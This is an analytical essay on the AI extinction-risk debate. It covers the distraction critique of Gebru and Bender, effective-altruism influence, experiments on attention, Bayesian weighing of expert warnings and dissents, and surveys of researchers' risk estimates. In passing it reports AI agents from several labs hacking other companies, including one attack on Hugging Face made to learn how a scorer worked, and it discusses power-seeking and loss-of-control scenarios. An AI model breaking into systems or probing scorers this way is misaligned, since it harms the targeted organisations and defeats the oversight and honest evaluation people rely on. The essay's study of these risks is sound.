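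Jordan was less generous, telling Cerf that young people who resign in this way know that they will attract attention, that it lets them feel virtuous, and that they "already have their stock options", so they give up less than they suggest. He is right that they may give up less than it seems. However, a person who owns options in a company usually wants its value to rise, and calling for outsiders to restrain the company is a strange way to achieve that. Jordan would also have to claim that fear raises the company's value, which is the point in dispute.

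In March, Ng had written on X that he respects people who are sincerely concerned that AI may lead to extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them. He objected to what he called an anti-AI coalition that keeps looking for whatever arguments will slow AI down. By that standard, Coxon is among the people he respects.

### Effective altruism

LeCun gave another explanation for the alarm inside AI companies. In Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. This movement began by asking how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and a large part of it came to see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. LeCun called it "super toxic" and said that its followers inside the laboratories suffer from a "paranoia" that leads to bad decisions. (Gebru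 and the philosopher Émile Torres have a broader critique of the ideas behind it.)

LeCun pointed to a family connection between Anthropic and the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder close to the movement. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views. LeCun said Dario Amodei keeps his distance in public but is "totally into it", and called him "completely deluded".

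The movement has influenced the debate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and, in 2022, about $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the next year. But this explanation competes with the claim that companies invented the fear to sell products. If LeCun is right, people who already feared AI brought that fear into the companies they founded or joined, and if Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings.

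Agreement among members of a movement is weak evidence if they would have agreed whatever the facts, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. There is some reason to suspect this of effective altruists. Many were worried about AI by 2015, when no machine could hold a sensible conversation, so the abilities of language models can't have been their original reason. They relied on general arguments about intelligent agents, which may have been foresight or may have been reasoning that no event could correct.

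This doesn't explain the converts very well. Hinton and Bengio made their careers outside the movement and changed their minds after seeing what the new models could do. Bengio's institute did receive part of a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017 for research on the risks of advanced AI. But two years later, in the Facebook argument with LeCun and Russell, Bengio was still not warning of extinction. About a third of the grant went to Joelle Pineau and a colleague at McGill University, and in 2023 Pineau dismissed the warnings Bengio was giving.

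## The ethics critics' argument that extinction talk distracts

Even a sincere warning can do harm if it takes up attention that something else needs. This is the main complaint of ethics critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Their distraction argument goes roughly like this:

1. The public, the press and lawmakers have limited time and effort to spend on AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of it away from harms that are happening now, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and autonomous weapons.
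3. It also moves responsibility from the companies that build AI to an imagined machine.
4. So people should reject the warnings.

People can reject a warning because they do not believe it or because they think other problems should come first. These premises support only the second position, since none of them implies that extinction will not happen. A town that spends its whole flood budget preparing for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood may neglect the drains that overflow every winter, even though the larger flood is a real possibility.

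The distraction argument works only if the risk of extinction is small, distant or impossible to reduce. If engineers said the dam above a town had a one in ten chance of failing this decade, few people would accuse them of distracting the town from its drains. So the critics can't ignore the size of the risk, and most of them also deny that it is large.

### From the pause letter to *The AI Con*

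The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and Bender replied in a statement with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* dates to 31 March 2023. In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion toward the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

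Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate) repeated the point about priorities when Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May. Fortune reported that she told the Associated Press it was a privilege to skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". In that remark, she did not say whether the more distant danger was real.

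Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a more personal criticism. At Google, she had organised employees against a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. She says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had shown no solidarity with Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they took real risks earlier in their careers. Hinton had also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found that stunning because people already losing work or facing discrimination might well find those harms existential.

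Hinton did not respond to the magazine. If Whittaker is right, he failed colleagues who needed him, but that does not make his prediction about AI less likely to come true. Her more general point was that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that a famous scientist who stays silent while a company punishes its critics helps make it unsafe. Researchers who fear extinction also need to be able to raise their concerns safely.

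Bender and Alex Hanna set out the fullest early version of the argument in their August 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They also described the repetitive and often traumatic work of gig workers who label disturbing material so that chatbots will avoid it. Workers around the world compete for these jobs by accepting lower pay. Bender and Hanna urged policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research into such harms instead of corporate laboratory reports that outsiders cannot check.

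Their book, *The AI Con* (2025), argues that people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe that its development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. This fits Hinton, who has called the development of AI inevitable, but not the pause letter, which argued that society could stop.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examined where such beliefs came from in their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The title refers to an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. According to the discussion in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the acronym was needed because the movements share so many people that listing every connection became unmanageable. Gebru said there that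 her main interest was the influence of eugenics. The paper traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It argues that the same discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build such a machine, and that the movement's members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Even if that history is correct in every detail, it can't show that the danger is unreal, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. But in the paper, Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build tools for defined tasks. Many people who fear extinction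 want the same thing, partly because they agree that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

### Denying the risk as well

Natasha Lennard came closest to making the argument without denying the risk. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. In her Intercept column *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that whatever the three men believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

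The other critics go further. Bender and Hanna called the idea of all-powerful machines destroying humanity a "fantasy" in a 2023 article, and in their book they describe the evidence for such scenarios as thin or even nonexistent. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeated that passage in September for readers frightened by the latest warnings. Gebru thinks the claims are overblown. Whittaker told Fast Company that the threat was "largely kind of made up".

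These denials rest partly on the view that language models understand nothing, which has turned out to be a poor guide to what the models can do. Whittaker also argued that there was no evidence of a spark of consciousness in the models, but a model wouldn't need to be conscious to pursue a harmful subgoal. She added that people could still unplug the servers. That was a reasonable point about the systems of 2023, but unplugging works only if somebody notices the need for it in time.

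The critics' position is therefore weaker than the distraction argument alone suggests. If they drop the denial, they need another reason to put present harms first. One possible reason is that harms that have already happened are certain and people know a good deal about how to reduce them, whereas nobody is sure how to reduce the risk of extinction. That would justify spending a great deal on present harms, but not silence about extinction, because people will not learn how to reduce that risk without working on it.

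### Whether a bridge can decide to collapse

In 2026 the critics put more weight on responsibility. Bender told the BBC in May that AI companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face gave the critics a concrete case to argue about. In an interview with *Wired*, Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" (passage posted on Mastodon by a reader, Moskovitz 2026). She said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient.

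She made the argument again in October, saying on *Democracy Now!* that companies ought to be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", Goodman reports. She had just won a Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the alternative Nobel Prize, for her work on AI's harms. The headline of *别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, means "Don't let 'models out of control' become a reason to excuse companies from liability".

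Gebru is right that the builder is responsible, and a company would be glad for people to think its software decided to commit a break-in. But investigators of a fallen bridge also work out how it fell, so that the next engineer knows. With an AI agent, part of the explanation is what it was trying to achieve. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a scorer worked, and a company that refused to ask about their aims would have missed this. Asking about those aims does not excuse OpenAI.

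People who warn of extinction can also blame companies directly, as Coxon did. A law could make developers pay for the damage their agents do, whether or not the agents have goals.

On the day Lennard's column appeared, The Nation, another magazine on the American left, published the opposite view. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. He pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face was one of several. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other companies, Meta had disclosed one, and OpenAI had confirmed that its agents got into RubyGems, a store of code used across the industry. These break-ins are hard to place on either side of the critics' division, because they harmed real organisations in 2026 and also resemble the early steps of what the warners fear.

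### Testing whether fear crowds out concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other harms. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

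Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

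The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the changes in those ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

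| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

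Only one of the seven ratings fell. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. The only statistically significant change was an increase. In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses.

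The study is weaker evidence about attention, which the critics say is limited, because a participant can rate both dangers highly but an editor can lead the front page with only one story. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following the news for years. Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

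Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings are unlikely to be drawing many people away from campaigns about present harms. The warnings might still sway a few hundred officials and donors, which a survey of the public would not detect.

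### Budgets and legislation

The critics' case is strongest if the total effort put into AI policy is fixed. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and then begins to spend 40 hours on extinction. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 40 hours. But if the alarm raises the total to 150, present harms get 110 hours, more than before, even though their share has dropped to 73 percent. So extinction's growing share of the debate does not by itself show that present harms get less attention.

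In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at what governments and companies had done. They are mostly philosophers, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They break the distraction argument into four claims about talk of extinction: that it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies turn the debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present.

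They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Companies still react to present harms when their reputation suffers. In February 2024 Google's chief executive took the company's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which he called "unacceptable". In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers.

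Swoboda and colleagues also point to steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and to continued funding for organisations that work on it. This evidence shows that present harms kept getting attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody has measured that, and it would be hard to do. The Biden order is also a weaker example than it was, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That ended its measures on both bias and catastrophe, and fear of extinction was not the reason.

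The critics' best example is probably the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of habitats. But much of the present harm from AI is global too. The workers who label data for American chatbots often live in poorer countries, and their pay would have been a good subject for an international meeting.

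Some legislators have agreed with the critics that present harms should come first, without denying the risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords committee nevertheless said it could not rule out catastrophic risks, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

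In the United States, the alarm of September 2026 seems to have drawn more attention to regulation. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, shares the critics' frustration that companies profit from the hype and avoid accountability. But she calls it good news that more lawmakers were talking seriously about rules for AI. She mentions new activity in states and cities and a bipartisan safety bill in Congress. That bill had stalled by then, so the attention had not yet led to a federal law against either kind of harm.

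### Rules for both kinds of harm

Present harms and extinction compete less if one set of rules can deal with both. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to do this. The "systemic risks" it describes for the most powerful general-purpose models include discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, as well as help with chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Other parts of the Act ban some uses of AI outright and regulate its use in areas such as hiring and policing.

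A law that covers both kinds of harm may still treat them unequally. The EU's 2025 code of practice, written to help developers comply, lists four risks they must always examine: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't one of the four, although developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. The critics worry about choices like this, which an opinion survey would not have revealed.

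Some measures help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may make a model fairer but might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Better pay for data labellers would not prevent one either. Outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help with both kinds, so campaigners on each side could ask for them together without agreeing about extinction.

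The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not settle the problem of autonomous weapons, one of the harms on the critics' own list. Some people who fear extinction also worry about these weapons. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power-seeking, left Google DeepMind over them and still ranks extinction as the greater danger. One person can't show how most people divide their attention, but Turner's fear of extinction did not stop him from giving up his job over a present harm.

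## How the dissent changes the count of expert opinion

People who can't settle these arguments for themselves often count experts instead. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. He asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier winner, to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had always been more anxious about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less. He agreed to help because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

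Gowers decided to study the question. Most people won't, so they have to decide how much weight to give two famous warnings and a famous dissent.

### Two warnings and one dissent

Suppose an eminent researcher would warn the public with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.3 if it is not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2, so it doubles the odds that the risk is serious. Two independent warnings multiply the odds by 4.

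For simplicity, suppose that every researcher who does not warn dissents. A dissent then has probability 0.4 if the risk is serious and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.57. Two warnings and one dissent multiply the odds of a serious risk by 2 × 2 × 0.57, or about 2.3. Someone who first gave a serious risk a 2 percent chance would raise that to 7.5 percent after the warnings, then lower it to 4.5 percent after the dissent.

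If the second researcher warned only because the first one had, the second warning adds nothing. The total is then 2 × 0.57, or about 1.1, and the same person ends up at 2.3 percent, almost where they started.

All these inputs are invented, but varying them shows which ones matter most.

| Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Two warnings multiply the odds by | One dissent multiplies them by | All three together |
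|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 144 | 0.42 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.14 | 1.3 |

The chance of a false alarm makes the biggest difference. If eminent researchers almost never raise false alarms, two warnings are powerful evidence and a single dissent barely weakens them, but the warnings mean little if researchers raise false alarms half the time. In the last row, researchers are better at recognising a real danger, yet the total is lower, because a dissent from someone who would nearly always notice the danger is very reassuring.

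Real researchers can also say nothing, as most did in 2023, or decline to give an opinion, as Kyunghyun Cho did. Cho's refusal barely changes the odds.

### Shared teachers and borrowed arguments

Most experts form their views partly on their own and partly from their peers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Yoshua Bengio adopts Geoffrey Hinton's view, and that otherwise he judges independently with the original probabilities. Once Hinton has warned, Bengio will warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.65 if it is not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). His warning then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by about 1.2 instead of 2.

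Closeness among the three laureates weakens Bengio's agreement with Hinton as evidence, but not Yann LeCun's dissent. If LeCun too had a 50 percent chance of going along with Hinton, his chance of dissenting would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 if the risk was serious and from 0.7 to 0.35 if it was not. The ratio would still be 0.57. On these figures, all three statements together multiply the odds that the risk is serious by about 1.4.

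The field is small, and ties of this kind connect researchers within each camp and across the two. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career and was later a colleague of Bengio's at Bell Labs. Bengio did postdoctoral research with Michael Jordan, who also supervised Andrew Ng's doctoral thesis. Joelle Pineau and LeCun were colleagues at Meta, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru were co-authors. LeCun's dissent counts in full because he disagreed with a former mentor, but Pineau's adds less to the count than the dissent of someone with no ties to LeCun would.

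Experts who have never met can also depend on one another's arguments. Hinton and Bengio both worry that an AI will derive harmful subgoals, an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom published years before either man adopted it. If the idea is wrong, both warnings lose much of their support. The dissenters' reasons are more varied. LeCun expects that machines will have no wish to dominate, Melanie Mitchell doubted that the systems of 2023 had any agency, and Ng sees no route to extinction. Their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence because a single mistake could not have misled all of them.

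Warnings that arrive together need the same care. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field were backing him. One of them, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had studied such risks for years, so he was hardly copying Coxon. But one event prompted all the endorsements, so a reader should not treat each as a fresh discovery.

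The signatures on the extinction statement should not be counted as independent evidence, because many of the signers had read the same few authors, and each could see that Hinton and Bengio were on the list. If each of the first 350 signatures doubled the odds that the statement was right, together they would multiply those odds by a number with 106 digits, which would make anybody certain.

### Two ways to average

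Some experts give a number, but the method of combining the numbers can decide the answer. The bottom of Hinton's range is 10 percent, and Ng's figure is one in 10 million. The ordinary average of the two is about 5 percent. The other common method multiplies the odds and takes the square root. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9, and Ng's figure is odds of about 1 to 10 million. Their product is about 1 to 90 million, and its square root is about 1 to 9,500, or roughly 0.01 percent.

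The two results differ by a factor of nearly 500, which is enough to change what people should do. Gowers reports an argument that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. They might manage that if the risk is 5 percent, but they can't if it is 0.01 percent, because the total risk is then smaller than the proposed cut.

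The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one of the two experts understands the situation, but doesn't know which one. The figures of 10 percent and practically zero then each have a 50 percent chance of being right, so the estimate is 5 percent. Under this rule, a dissenter who carries the same weight as one warner can at most halve the estimate, however sure he is.

Averaging the odds suits someone who thinks that each expert has seen different evidence and weighed it sensibly. If news doubles both Hinton's and Ng's odds, this method gives the same result whether the doubling comes before or after the averaging. With ordinary averages, doubling first gives 9.1 percent and averaging first gives 9.5 percent. Averaging the odds has also done well in forecasting contests, though on questions where few people give answers as extreme as Ng's.

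Averaging the odds gives too much influence to overconfident estimates. If Ng had said one in a trillion, the average of the odds would have dropped to about one in 3 million, while the ordinary average would have stayed at 5 percent. The method therefore makes sense only if people have good grounds for their tiny numbers. Allowing for a 10 percent chance of a flaw in Ng's reasoning could raise his figure to about 1 in 10,000, and averaging the odds would then give 0.3 percent, thirty times as much as before.

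LeCun's estimate is hard to use because it is imprecise, and small differences near zero can change the combined figure a lot. Field describes it as effectively zero but cites a 2023 post that he labels as under 1 percent. If LeCun's estimate is 1 percent, combining it with Hinton's 10 percent by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, the same method gives 0.3 percent. The ordinary average hardly changes, falling from 5.5 to 5.0 percent.

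The experts' figures also cover different periods. Hinton's covers the next few decades, Ng's covers a century, and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" covers ten years. If Hinton meant 10 percent over 30 years, and the danger stayed constant, his figure for a century would be about 30 percent, and its ordinary average with Ng's would be 15 percent instead of 5. The danger might not stay constant, since people could learn to control the technology. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly objects that Hubinger's figure has no data behind it and makes the claim sound scientific, but she gives its deadline as 2030, which is six years too early.

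The experts' estimates also refer to different outcomes. Ng estimated only the risk of a takeover by a rogue system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's range alongside estimates of up to 20 percent from Elon Musk and 25 percent from Dario Amodei. Amodei was talking about things going very badly, which need not mean that everyone dies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" in such estimates usually includes the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

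### How the dissenters' arguments affect the count

If the complaint that Hinton and Bengio are speaking outside their field is right, their warnings are less informative, but so are the dissents of LeCun and Ng. Suppose this means that an eminent researcher would warn with probability 0.5 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not. Two warnings and a dissent then multiply the odds that the risk is serious by 1.3 instead of 2.3.

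Evidence that an expert is biased lowers the weight of that expert's dissent alone. If Ng's business interests would lead him to dissent 65 percent of the time when the risk was serious and 70 percent of the time when it was not, his dissent would multiply the odds of serious risk by 0.93, barely changing them. The weight of Jordan's dissent would stay the same. Most of the evidence about motives is much weaker than this, because it shows that someone had an interest but not that it changed what they said.

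Readers can, however, directly judge the argument about whether capable machines would seek power. Someone who has worked through the cases of the coffee robot and the attack on Hugging Face should adjust their estimate accordingly. They should not then count LeCun's opinion as separate evidence, because it rests mainly on the argument they have just judged. The same applies to Hinton's opinion and his argument about subgoals.

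Forecasting records slightly change how much weight each expert's opinion should get. LeCun's record counts against him, and some people on the other side have better ones. Williams notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. Neither man's record is much evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

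The argument that talk of extinction takes attention from biased software does not affect the probability of extinction. A researcher who believes it could say so whether the risk was 20 percent or nearly zero, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The list of eight well-known dissenters therefore contains fewer judgments about probability than it seems to. LeCun, Mitchell, Ng and Jordan doubted or denied the danger itself, but Cho and Pineau took no clear position on it. Bender and Gebru denied it partly because of doubts about language models, and those doubts have held up poorly.

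### Mitchell's objection to the surveys

A few famous people are a poor sample of a profession, because reporters call those who have strong opinions. Surveys of ordinary researchers should be more representative. By the spring of 2023, people who feared extinction were often claiming that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of it. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, names Max Tegmark and the writers Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari among those who got this wrong. He also points to Mitchell, who disputed the claim that year in a piece subtitled "Fact-checking a widespread claim".

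The claim about "half of AI researchers" came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to everyone who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 people, or 17 percent, replied. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the claim. Their median answer was 10 percent, so "half" meant about 81 people who answered 10 percent or more. Another 149 answered a more general version of the question, and their median was 5 percent.

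In October 2023 the group ran a much larger survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those contacted. The group asked every respondent to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent. The group then asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

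| Version of the question | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause involving future AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Through human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any cause involving future AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The new survey addresses the complaint about small numbers but not the one about who replied. The response rate alone means that the share of the whole group who would give 10 percent or more on the first version could be anywhere from about 7 percent to 92 percent. The low figure assumes that everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10 percent, and the high figure assumes that they would all have given at least 10 percent.

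In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons to think that the truth is not near either end. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. Such people are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire to publicise the danger.

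According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders, and some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced the survey's wording. Grace replies that much of the money went to paying participants $50 each, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put it back. That is reasonable, but it concerns incentives, and the wording is open to criticism whoever paid for it.

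The second version of the question in the table covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI, which can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet its median was twice as high. The respondents were also inconsistent about timing. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but of doing every job better only by 2116. Grace and colleagues note that in another study, members of the public lowered their estimates of such risks nearly a millionfold after researchers showed them examples of very unlikely events and changed the form of the question. Grace doubts that the AI researchers who wrote 5 percent meant a tiny chance, since they could have written 0 or 1. She is more worried that many were thinking of some disaster other than literal extinction, and she says their comments contain some evidence of this.

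The choice of average also matters, because a campaigner could accurately quote either the median or the mean. On the first version, the median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

Even so, the survey helps show how unusual the dissenters are. On the question that everybody answered, 42 percent of the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance. More than half thought other people's worries about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research, as LeCun and Mitchell often say. Of 11 traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, the typical respondent gave only one, taking actions to gain power, a less than even chance. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and nearly half of those who expected a good future on balance still saw at least a 5 percent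 chance of something like extinction. Senior researchers answered much like junior ones, so there is little sign that eminent researchers lean towards either camp.

Field's much smaller survey suggests why the answers vary so widely. His respondents tended to fall into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the danger. The other saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. A respondent's answer to one of these questions helped predict the rest, so five sceptical answers from one person are not five independent judgments and may all come from the same view of what AI is.

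Respondents' views were less extreme than the public dispute. Although 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. That is a sensible position for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent but often reads that it is 50 percent.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

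Surveys from 2023 are old for this field. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions every month to a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of the heads of AI companies.

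So far the panel seems to have been too cautious about capability. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panellists have changed their minds only slowly. In nine months, the experts' ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose by an average of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

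The experts' estimates of the danger depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts it at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Anyone who thinks events since 2023 have made rapid progress more likely should therefore lean toward the higher number.

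A catastrophe of that size would leave most people alive. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts gave a 12 percent chance to a similar catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance to extinction. If the same ratio held now, the panel's estimates of 2 and 10 percent would correspond to extinction risks of about 0.5 and 2.5 percent.

The table compares several groups.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Source |
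|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
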